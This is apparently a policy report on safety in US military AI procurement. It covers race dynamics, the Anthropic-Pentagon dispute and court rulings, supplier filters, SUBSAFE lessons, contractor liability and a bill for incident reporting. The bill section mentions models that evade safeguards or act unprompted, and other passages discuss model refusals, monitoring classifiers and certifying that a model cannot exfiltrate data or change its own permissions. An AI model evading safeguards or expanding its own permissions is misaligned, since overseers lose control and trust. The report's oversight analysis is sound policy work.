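The value of second place depends on how long a lead lasts. Abiri argues that leads in AI are short, and cites a Stanford report in which the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. If a rival can catch up within months, second place is worth nearly as much as first, so a state gains little by cutting tests to finish first. The argument is weaker for a state that expects AI to speed up AI development, because a short lead might then grow into a permanent one.

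Hatz reports that scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, since AI is a general-purpose technology with uses far beyond weapons, but many accept that there could be an arms race in military AI. The naval case is also less clear-cut than its reputation. 1914-1918-online notes that many historians of the Royal Navy now play down how much Germany drove British policy before 1914.

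Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls that story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The US government has also allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China, which is inconsistent with a race. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, much as Britain reacted to ships that Germany was not building.

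Belief in a race can by itself lower safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies use this belief to replace established limits on acceptable risk with vaguer ones of their own. They contrast these companies with Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb. Even during the Cold War, Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about one death a year per 10,000 people, and he thought elected governments should decide what risk was acceptable.

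But Starr's limit was for civilian power plants, and the military took greater risks with its weapons. In 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had kept one of them from exploding. Khlaaf and Myers West argue more convincingly that unreliable or insecure models would give adversaries weaknesses to exploit, and a defense official can use that argument for safety while acknowledging the rivalry.

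### What outsiders know about Chinese buying

The Chinese military publishes some of its purchase notices. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found 343 AI contracts among about 66,000 purchase records from 2020. They estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, a total that would not include secret contracts. Many of the suppliers were young private companies rather than the state's traditional arms makers. The total covers many kinds of AI, including drone software, so it isn't comparable with the $800 million ceiling on the American agreements of 2025.

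Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen Chinese military tenders that year mentioned models from DeepSeek, a company whose AI the US Department of Defense is not allowed to buy. The tenders show that the Chinese military wants general-purpose models, but not that the systems work or that soldiers use them.

Much less is known about how China tests military AI. Its government gave the United Nations a paper in 2021 calling for human control over military AI. It endorsed an international statement on responsible military use of AI in The Hague in 2023 but not a more detailed one in Seoul in 2024. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of these statements includes a test that AI systems must pass. China's 2023 rules for generative AI cover services offered to the public, so they do not apply to the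 military's internal systems.

Chinese officers appear to worry about AI's reliability. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defense experts, many of whom doubted that AI was trustworthy enough for combat. In 2023 the Chinese military's equipment department asked the public to report corruption in contracts going back to 2017, and in 2024 the Communist Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former head of that department, for bribery. A military with corrupt inspectors may deploy systems quickly and then find that they don't work.

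The evidence that each side's purchases drive the other's is thin. Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, found in 2017 that its strategists followed American AI programs closely and feared falling a generation behind. Hegseth's memo shows similar fears on the American side. But neither government publishes enough about its orders to compile a table like the one for battleships. An American official deciding whether to skip a test is mostly guessing what China will do.

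### One project run by the state

A government could respond to race pressure by merging its developers into one project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches people in all mental tasks. In a merged project, the state would be close to a developer of AI rather than a buyer.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether this is a good idea but proposes seven safety features in case it happens:

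- Staff would have to report dangerous capabilities, with an emergency channel and protection for people who dissent.
- Set risk levels would trigger a pause, and work would need a safety case to pass each checkpoint.
- A board of technical experts would have legal power over decisions such as training a new model.
- Auditors and a separate risk team would check the project's managers.
- One division would follow rival states and prepare for crises.
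- Another group would develop ways to verify an international agreement.
- The board would limit how far AI could automate the project's own research.

The emergency channel has a precedent in a US system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, that system cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Speed would matter because the first people to see a dangerous capability would be engineers, several levels below anyone who could stop the project.

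The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* gives a rough idea of what a merger would do. When μ is 1, four companies with an enmity of 0.5 choose a safety level of 0.5. If a merger leaves two state projects with twice the enmity, they also choose 0.5. Having fewer competitors makes the race safer, but greater enmity between states could cancel the gain.

With a single project, the government would also have no competitor to switch to after a failed test. The project's board might be the only body able to refuse a model, so the proposal depends heavily on Congress giving the board that power by law. Otherwise, the officials who set the deadline would also decide whether to pause.

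## Agreeing who controls the supplier's safeguards

The government would be limiting itself if it created a board that could refuse a model. The United States has accepted such limits before, on its nuclear weapons. Military planners wanted weapons that would always work when the president gave the order and never explode otherwise. These aims conflict because every lock or safety switch is another part that can fail when the order comes.

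### Locks and accident protection on nuclear weapons

In December 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured NATO airbases with members of Congress. He saw allied pilots sitting in jets loaded with American nuclear bombs, with only one American sentry, armed with a rifle, to prevent an unauthorized takeoff. Engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, adapted a switch that kept a bomb from arming until someone entered the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in NATO.

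Many commanders disliked the locks because they worried that a code might arrive too late or a lock might jam. Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, was slow to accept codes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later wrote that the command kept its launch codes set to eight zeros until 1977, though the Air Force denied this. Submarine crews could launch without a code from outside the boat until the late 1990s, about 35 years after Kennedy's order. The Navy reasonably argued that a submerged boat might never receive a code if an attack had destroyed the transmitters.

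Weapons needed separate protection against accidents, because locks don't protect them in a fire or a crash. In 1968 Carl Walske, who headed the committee linking the military to the weapons makers, set a standard that an accident should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear explosion. The Department of Defense later listed 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a one-in-1,000 chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of at least one would have been about 3 percent. Under Walske's standard, it would have been at most about one in 31,000.

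Sandia's engineers met the standard with two kinds of part. A "strong link" kept electricity from the detonators unless it received a unique signal, and a "weak link" was designed to fail early in a fire, disabling the bomb before the strong link failed. The first bomb with this design entered service in 1977, but thousands of older weapons stayed in use. Eric Schlosser describes in *Command and Control* (2013) how Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia manager, began pressing the government in 1974 to fix or retire them. The Air Force preferred to spend its money on new weapons. In 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from them. The Air Force kept one older type of missile on its alert bombers until 1990, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered it removed.

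The laboratories and civilian officials made the state spend more on safety, but it took decades, and the people who had to use the weapons opposed it. The laboratories had an advantage that an AI developer lacks, because the government held the codes to the locks their engineers designed. No commander had to fear that a laboratory would refuse to unlock a bomb. The locks also made it easier to justify leaving weapons at allied bases.

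### The two uses Anthropic refused

An AI developer designs its safeguards and decides when to change them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of safeguards in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human intentions, runs software that detects and sometimes blocks harmful activity, and has customers agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the government version, the detection software could only record risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. The usage policy was a contract term that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

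In the fall of 2025, the department and Anthropic were discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On January 9, 2026, in the same memo that set the 30-day deadline for new models, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's own limits are stricter. Tillipman points out that the memo goes beyond contract wording by also telling the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Those constraints could include filters and refusals built into the model.

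Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and told him that the company's concerns were understandable but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a company out of sensitive systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused on February 26.

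The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defense contractors from commercial dealings with the company. On March 3 Hegseth signed formal determinations under two laws, and the department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, was still sending him contract wording, with the comment "I think we are very close here". Anthropic sued on March 9 in San Francisco and in Washington.

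### The fear of interference during an operation

The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* quotes government lawyers warning that Anthropic could, at its own discretion, disable its technology or change the model's behavior before or during a military operation. A commander who had planned around Claude would then have no time to find a replacement.

The department had some reasons for this worry. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports from the court's opinion that Claude's built-in limits had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed in December that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. After the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an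 Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working.

The government also argued that voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but not a company's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for a think tank close to the administration and filed a brief supporting the government.

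Anthropic replied that it could not do what the government feared, because once it had delivered a model, it could not open, change or shut it down, or see what soldiers typed into it. Replacing the model meant training a new one, which the department and its cloud providers tested before use. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use its executive had asked about.

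Amodei's reasons for the two limits were partly technical. He told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance with it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He also thought existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

Anthropic seems right about a model already on the network. The government has a better argument about the next version, since no test can cover every request a soldier might make, and a new model might refuse a request that the old one would have answered. But that could happen with any supplier's new model. A buyer can reduce the risk with contract terms that let it keep running the version it has already accepted for a fixed period and require the supplier to disclose every type of request the model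 is trained to refuse. Neither term requires the supplier to permit autonomous weapons.

### What the courts decided

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a hearing beforehand. The first of the two laws, from 2010, concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system or secretly add harmful functions, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also pointed to contradictions in the government's behavior, since Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and officials were still discussing work with it on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. Lin left the department free to buy from another supplier.

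The appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend that designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war.

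On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 for the government in case No. 26-1049. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the opinion, reports that the 2018 law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this required no bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic had good intentions and did not dispute that it lacked a remote off switch. But he wrote that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". He also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI policy.

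Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, in dissent, read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law targets deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA similarly objects that the ruling treats open license terms like hostile acts. CCIA is a trade association whose members sell to the government, and it had backed Anthropic in court.

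The two courts agree more than their results suggest. The majority in Washington said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law. But they differ over the government's motive, which Lin found was largely to punish speech.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed smaller panels that sided with the executive. Until the full court acts, a supplier negotiating limits has to assume that the 2018 law can apply to it.

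The designation costs a developer far more than losing a contract would. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, at least ten times the ceiling of its 2025 agreement. The ruling may also discourage candor. A developer gives the government grounds to call it a risk if it says openly that its model is not ready for some use and puts that into a contract, but not if it stays silent.

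### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work hours after Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was rushed. The agreement allows any lawful use and refers to existing laws and policies on autonomous weapons, surveillance and intelligence. Tillipman thinks the important difference from Anthropic's proposal is who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted explicit bans that it could enforce, while OpenAI's terms usually let the department decide what the law permits. Any remedy for OpenAI would come months or years after the disputed use.

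Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most downloaded app in the App Store. On March 2 Altman announced amendments, one of which bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman warns that this could still allow an analyst to collect information on Americans as a by-product of another task. OpenAI also said defense intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services.

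OpenAI relies more on its technical safeguards, which it calls a safety stack. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI controls access and monitoring, and staff with security clearances oversee the work. The company can update its classifiers, programs that flag or block certain requests, and check for itself whether anyone has crossed its limits. Tillipman considers these safeguards potentially the most meaningful protection in the deal because they can prevent misuse.

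It also gives OpenAI more power to interfere during an operation than Anthropic had. A live classifier controlled by the supplier could block a lawful request during a battle. The public terms do not settle whether the classifier or the "any lawful use" clause would prevail. If the department feared interference above all, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's. This suggests that the department cared at least as much about who had the formal authority to decide.

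Google's terms are known mainly from press reports. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to classified use for any lawful government purpose. The reported wording is that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operations, and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

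| Question | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement | Google's agreement, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are autonomous weapons and mass surveillance banned? | Yes, by contract | Only so far as law and policy ban them, plus the March wording on surveillance | Discouraged without human oversight |
| Who decides whether a use is allowed? | Anthropic could object under its contract | The department, subject to later dispute | The department |
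| Who controls the filters and monitoring? | The department, once it has the model | OpenAI | Google, but it must adjust them on request |

Whether a filter is worth keeping depends on how much harm a wrong refusal does. Suppose users make 100,000 requests a day, one in a million is dangerous, and a filter catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly blocks one legitimate request in 1,000. Over ten days, it will stop an average of 0.9 dangerous requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones. The filter is then worth keeping only if a dangerous request does at least roughly 1,100 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That is probably true in an office, where a refusal wastes a minute, but it is much less clear in a firefight.

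The filter could stay in both settings if it had an override like the one on the nuclear locks. A senior defense official outside the unit could hold the override code, use it without delay when needed, and record the reason. The supplier would learn of each override afterwards, as far as secrecy allowed. This would meet Michael's objection to calling a company for permission, while keeping the decision away from the person who most wants the request to go through. It would not satisfy Anthropic on autonomous weapons, because the department could always override a ban.

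### The civilian clause and NSPM-11

The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a similar requirement in March 2026. According to Tillipman, its draft clause would bar AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". This would affect how the model itself behaves. Almost all of a model's refusals are at the supplier's discretion, since few laws require a developer to make its model refuse even a request for help with a weapon. An official could narrow the clause by exempting a listed set of refusals that protect the public from serious harm.

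To comply, a developer might have to train a less restrictive version, and that training can weaken other safeguards, much as Qi and colleagues found. The developer could sell that version only to the government. But if it built one product for everyone, as companies did with accessible software, the public could also get a model that refuses less.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), the June 5 memorandum on buying new models faster, also added pressure because its 120-day deadline left officials little time to negotiate special terms. The deadline fell on October 3, eight days after the appeals court ruling improved their bargaining position, so they were already finishing their procedures by then. An official in a hurry will probably copy the "any lawful use" wording unchanged.

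### A limit on use is not a safety budget

A developer that bans the use of its models in autonomous weapons loses sales, but writing the ban costs almost nothing, and dropping it does not mean dismissing any safety researchers. A developer that accepts every lawful use could spend more on safety than one that refuses, so a buyer can learn little about either company's safety budget by counting the uses it bans.

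Accepting a new use can even raise safety spending. A developer that bans autonomous weapons has no need to test how its model picks targets. If it lifts the ban and the contract includes a demanding acceptance test, it has to pay for specialists, simulations and fixes. If the contract has no such test, the developer can sell the same model for a more dangerous job without spending more. An "any lawful use" clause therefore makes the testing terms more important.

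Rules on monitoring and filters affect spending more directly, because these safeguards require engineers, computing power and staff to investigate alerts. If a department makes a supplier switch them off, the supplier saves that money but also stops learning how its model fails. Claude Gov already worked much this way, since Anthropic could not see its risk scores. A contract could permit all lawful uses and still require monitoring, with the department's own cleared staff reading the alerts and telling the supplier about faults.

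### Did the dispute change anyone's safety work?

Some of OpenAI's safety spending on the classified network was probably additional, since it would not have needed cleared staff or classifiers there without the contract. But the company has not published what this cost, and the government redacted the "System Oversight" section of its February amendment. Public pressure led to the March amendments, which changed the terms of use more than they changed any known budget.

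Google reportedly agreed to adjust its filters, which could lower one kind of safety investment. But it had removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance from its published principles in February 2025, a year before the dispute came to a head. So the dispute could at most have pushed Google further in a direction it had already chosen.

Anthropic's own record is harder to interpret. On February 24, the day Amodei met Hegseth, the company replaced its policy on managing severe risks and dropped a promise to stop training new models if its safety measures fell behind. This changed its safety commitments more than giving up either of the two limits it was defending would have. The company said that rivals were racing ahead without similar promises and that regulation had not arrived. A policy of that size takes months to prepare, so the dispute is unlikely to have caused the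 change. The rivalry Anthropic blamed is partly over customers, but the Department of Defense supplied too little of its revenue to be the main reason for the change.

The effect on other companies may be larger but is harder to measure. In the San Francisco case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks, and trade associations said their members feared the same treatment. Both groups were arguing for Anthropic, and a fear of speaking up would not appear in a budget. One sign of it might be that developers' reports on new models stop listing military uses for which the models are not ready. An official could check by comparing reports issued before and after February 2026.

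## Keeping safety up after delivery

A system that passes a realistic acceptance test can still become dangerous if its users drop the precautions that made it safe. This probably happened to three British battlecruisers at Jutland.

### The battlecruisers that blew up

A battlecruiser carried a battleship's guns but had thinner armor, which made it faster. The battlecruisers Indefatigable, Queen Mary and Invincible each exploded after a few hits. Of the 3,326 men aboard the three ships, 17 survived, according to Naval Gazing's *There Seems To Be Something Wrong With Our Bloody Ships Today* (2018).

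The traditional explanation is that German shells went through the thin armor and set off the ammunition. Lambert (1998), in *"Our Bloody Ships" or "Our Bloody System"?*, notes that the weakness of the armor was about the only point on which nearly all authorities agreed. MacKay, Price and Wood (2016), in *Weight of Shell Must Tell*, give this view some support, judging that New Zealand, another of the older battlecruisers, could not have withstood concentrated German fire at medium range.

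But thin armor doesn't explain why turret fires could destroy British ships and did not destroy German ones. According to MacKay and colleagues, German turrets had no special advantage in protection. British shells burned out both of Derfflinger's rear turrets at Jutland, and the ship got home.

Crews on British ships sent cordite, the propellant, up from the magazine to the guns in silk bags. Doors and shutters could stop a turret fire from traveling down, but many crews left them open and piled up bags outside the magazines to load faster. *Battleship Design and Anti Flash* reports that divers later found bags stacked in the passageways below the guns. Invincible and Queen Mary were reputed to have the fastest gunnery in the navy. AMU Edge adds that the battlecruisers carried about 50 percent more ammunition than specified.

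Beatty, their admiral, encouraged the haste. MacKay and colleagues report that he thought rate of fire mattered more than accuracy, and that his base at Rosyth had no facilities for gunnery training. Crews could practice loading quickly in harbor, but they had to go to Scapa Flow, the main fleet's base, to practice hitting targets.

Beatty's flagship, Lion, survived a turret fire because a severely wounded marine officer ordered the magazine flooded. Lion's chief gunner, Alexander Grant, had also restored the limits on how much cordite could be outside the magazines. One ship's survival could be luck, but it fits the handling explanation well.

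Most recent historians put the main blame on handling. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* summarizes Lambert as blaming the practice of stacking cordite to raise the rate of fire. Roads to the Great War (2014) reports a similar verdict from a 2006 book by Lawrence Burr and Tony Bryan, who also point out that British cordite was less stable than German cordite. It is still unclear how much the armor contributed. Later experience can't settle the question because the navy both tightened its handling rules and added armor over the magazines after the battle.

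The doors worked when the Admiralty accepted the ships, so a better acceptance test would not have prevented the losses. An AI system can also pass its tests and then be used unsafely. A contract may require a person to approve each target that a model suggests, but if a command judges its staff by how many targets they process, they will soon approve suggestions without reading them. Only someone who checks how staff use the system after delivery will notice.

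### SUBSAFE

The strongest case of a state buyer raising safety began with the loss of a submarine already in service. USS Thresher joined the US Navy in 1961 and sank on April 10, 1963, during a deep dive after an overhaul, killing all 129 people aboard. The most likely cause was a failed pipe joint that let seawater into the engine room. The water probably shorted out electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and ice seems to have blocked the compressed air that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

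During the overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of Thresher's roughly 3,000 joints of this type with ultrasound and found about 14 percent below standard. It did not test the rest. At that rate, several hundred of the 3,000 may have been substandard.

The Navy started the SUBSAFE program 54 days after the sinking and issued its full requirements that December. In the meantime, it limited how deep its submarines could dive. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, stresses in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that the program is narrow. SUBSAFE certifies only that the hull will keep water out and that the crew can recover if it doesn't. Other programs cover the reactor, weapons and fire.

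To certify a submarine, the Navy needs what it calls objective quality evidence for the design, materials, construction and testing of every part inside a defined boundary. This evidence is a record of an observation, measurement or test that someone else can verify. An engineer's opinion that a valve is probably sound doesn't count, and neither does an estimated probability of failure. If the evidence for a part is missing, the shipyard has to produce it or replace the part.

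A submarine must also stay certified throughout its life. Anyone who opens a certified system for repair must document the work and show that the system again meets the requirements. Crews and shipyards must inspect certain parts at fixed intervals, or the submarine loses permission to dive to its full depth.

Leveson attributes much of the program's success to how the Navy divides authority. A program manager controls the money and the schedule but can choose only among options that an independent technical authority has approved. A separate safety and quality office checks that everyone has followed the rules. Neither the technical authority nor the safety office gains anything when a submarine leaves the yard on time. Under Hegseth's January 2026 memo, by contrast, the board that can waive testing requirements for AI exists to speed up delivery.

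Audit teams examine each submarine before it goes to sea, and they also audit the shipyards, the contractors and Navy headquarters. Staff take yearly training that includes a recording of Thresher breaking up. Leveson reports that the program's managers name ignorance, arrogance and complacency as their constant enemies. They had reason to worry about complacency, because a review had found that discipline had slipped. The Navy set up the independent safety office only after that review, in the mid-1980s.

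From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. It has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine at sea. The Navy had put off much of Scorpion's SUBSAFE work, partly to shorten an overhaul, though the cause of the sinking is still disputed.

The comparison somewhat overstates the program's effect. Most of the 16 boats lost were early, primitive ones, and the Navy lost only three submarines between 1946 and 1963. Cochino sank after a battery fire and Stickleback after a collision with a destroyer escort, so only Thresher's loss was the kind SUBSAFE aims to prevent. At one such loss in 17 years, the Navy could have expected three or four more by now. The chance of none would be about 1 in 40, although a rate based on a single sinking is very uncertain.

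SUBSAFE also hasn't stopped fraud. A metallurgist at the Bradken foundry in Tacoma, which cast steel parts for submarine hulls, faked or altered strength tests on more than 240 castings between 1985 and 2017. The audits missed the altered records for about 30 years, until a coworker noticed them. The Navy's inspectors at Homestead had similarly missed Carnegie's false reports.

### Could SUBSAFE work for AI?

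The Navy had advantages that an AI buyer lacks. It was the only American customer for nuclear submarines, and today two yards build them all. Its own sailors die when one sinks, so it bears much of the harm. Submarines also serve for 30 years or more, and the hazard is stable because water pressure at a given depth is the same as it was in 1963.

A single buyer, few suppliers and a slowly changing design were not enough by themselves to keep the space shuttle safe. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights. The Soviet navy and its Russian successor were also the only buyers of their submarines and relied on a handful of yards, yet they have lost at least four nuclear submarines since 1970. The investigators of the second shuttle disaster, in 2003, contrasted NASA with SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, because shuttle managers who were responsible for the schedule could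 also waive technical requirements. SUBSAFE's separation of those two responsibilities therefore probably deserves much of the credit for its safety record, and the Department of Defense could copy it without controlling the market.

Recertification would be harder to copy. Suppose the three companies on GenAI.mil each deliver a new model every month, and each model needs the 1,000-day acceptance test. Testing would take 36,000 working days a year, or about 160 people working full time. The Pentagon's independent testing office has 46 people. The department would have to limit full retests to the most dangerous uses and run less labor-intensive automated checks on the rest.

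The practice of limiting how deep uncertified submarines can dive is easier to copy. The department could allow each new version of a model to do office work immediately, but keep it out of targeting and any system where it can act without approval until the safety evidence is complete. Suppliers would then have a commercial reason to produce that evidence quickly.

The narrow scope may transfer best to AI. A certificate could cover one promise, such as that a model on a classified network cannot send data out or change its own permissions, and require evidence for every component that affects that promise. A program that tried to certify a model as safe in general would fail, because nobody could say what evidence was enough.

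Continuity is also a problem. Basumallik and colleagues note that the team Congress created to assess the department's AI models will disband at the end of 2030. A senior steering committee on advanced AI will end three years earlier and has no staff or budget of its own. SUBSAFE, by comparison, took more than 20 years to acquire an independent safety office.

### Who pays when a system fails

The Navy pays for a lost submarine, but the law can shield the company that built a faulty weapon. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. Its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned, and his father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded the father $725,000 against the manufacturer, Sikorsky, a division of United Technologies.

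In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The majority reasoned that suppliers would otherwise raise their prices to cover lawsuits, so the government would end up paying for lawsuits over its own design choices. It required the warning because suppliers could otherwise gain by hiding risks.

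The government contractor defense weakens a supplier's reason to make a product safer than the specifications require. Because only dangers the supplier knew of are relevant to the defense, it also gives the supplier some reason not to look for more.

An indemnity shifts the cost to taxpayers. Public Law 85-804, from 1958, lets the department promise to cover a contractor's losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks" beyond what insurance pays, unless the contractor's senior managers acted in bad faith. Injured people still get paid, whereas they may get nothing under the contractor defense. A supplier without a written indemnity can't count on the government to reimburse it. Makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military used in Vietnam, settled with veterans for $180 million in 1984, and in 1996 the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse two of them.

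Suppose a $10 million fix would remove a 10 percent chance of an accident that causes $400 million of harm. The fix is worth its cost to society, since it prevents $40 million of expected harm. The table shows whether a supplier that cared only about its legal costs would pay for it.

| Who pays for the accident | Supplier's expected saving from the fix | Would the supplier pay $10 million for it? |
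|---|---|---|
| The supplier | $40 million | Yes |
| The victims, because the contractor defense applies | $0 | No |
| The supplier up to $50 million, then the government | $5 million | No |
| The supplier up to $150 million, then the government | $15 million | Yes |

In this example, an indemnity preserves the supplier's incentive to fix faults if the supplier has to pay at least the first $100 million. A frontier developer would probably fix some faults anyway to protect its commercial reputation.

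No court seems to have settled how the contractor defense applies to a frontier model. The Supreme Court said in *Boyle* that a supplier of stock helicopters ordered by model number could not use the defense for a hatch the government had never considered. A commercial AI model resembles the stock helicopter. But if officials tell a developer to remove a particular filter and someone then gets hurt, the developer can argue that the government made that design choice. Google, which must reportedly adjust its filters on request, might have a better defense than a company that insisted on its own safeguards.

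Lawsuits are a weak incentive to keep models safe for battlefield use. Soldiers can't sue the government for injuries in service, and courts have also blocked some claims against contractors over combat operations. The threat of a lawsuit matters more for a model that gives bad maintenance advice at an American base.

### Reporting AI incidents to the Pentagon

Courts enforce the duty to warn in *Boyle* only after an accident, when someone sues. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand want developers to warn the department routinely. Their bill of October 2026, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would cover companies with AI agreements worth $100 million or more. Vincent reports that the bill would give the defense secretary 180 days to write the rules.

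Companies would have to describe their security measures and who has access to their models' weights, and disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have to report thefts of weights and similar incidents within 72 hours of discovery, and serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior within seven days of determining that they were material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

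The duty to search for past evasions could raise safety spending, because a company that signs the certificate needs a system for recording evasions, and false certification would be a serious legal risk. The reports could also protect the company, since a developer that has told the department about a danger has met the warning condition in *Boyle*.

The bill's weak points are in its definitions. A developer largely decides when a problem becomes material, so it can delay the start of the seven days by investigating slowly. If each of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users gave a faulty model one task a day, it would receive nearly 12 million more tasks in seven days. A contract should therefore let the department return to the previous version as soon as it has a credible warning. The bill also might not cover a developer that sells through an integrator and has no large agreement of its own, though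 the rules could close that gap.

Companies may also fear what the department will do with their reports. The appeals court ruling on Anthropic allows the government to treat a supplier as a risk even if the supplier has acted in good faith. A House subcommittee tried to reassure companies in a May 2026 draft. Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026) describes the proposed central program, which would track AI incidents and accept protected reports from soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. But the draft only bars adverse contract action based on a good-faith report "alone". The law firm also warns that broad reporting duties could make companies hesitate to share models with the government before they are finished, when testers can do the most good.

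Congress has moved some way toward the Senate proposal. On June 2, Gillibrand introduced a broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), which went to the Armed Services Committee. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, that bill already contained the 72-hour and seven-day deadlines and limits on autonomous weapons. The October bill kept the deadlines and gained a Republican sponsor. In an interview on Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described working on similar language for the annual defense bill.

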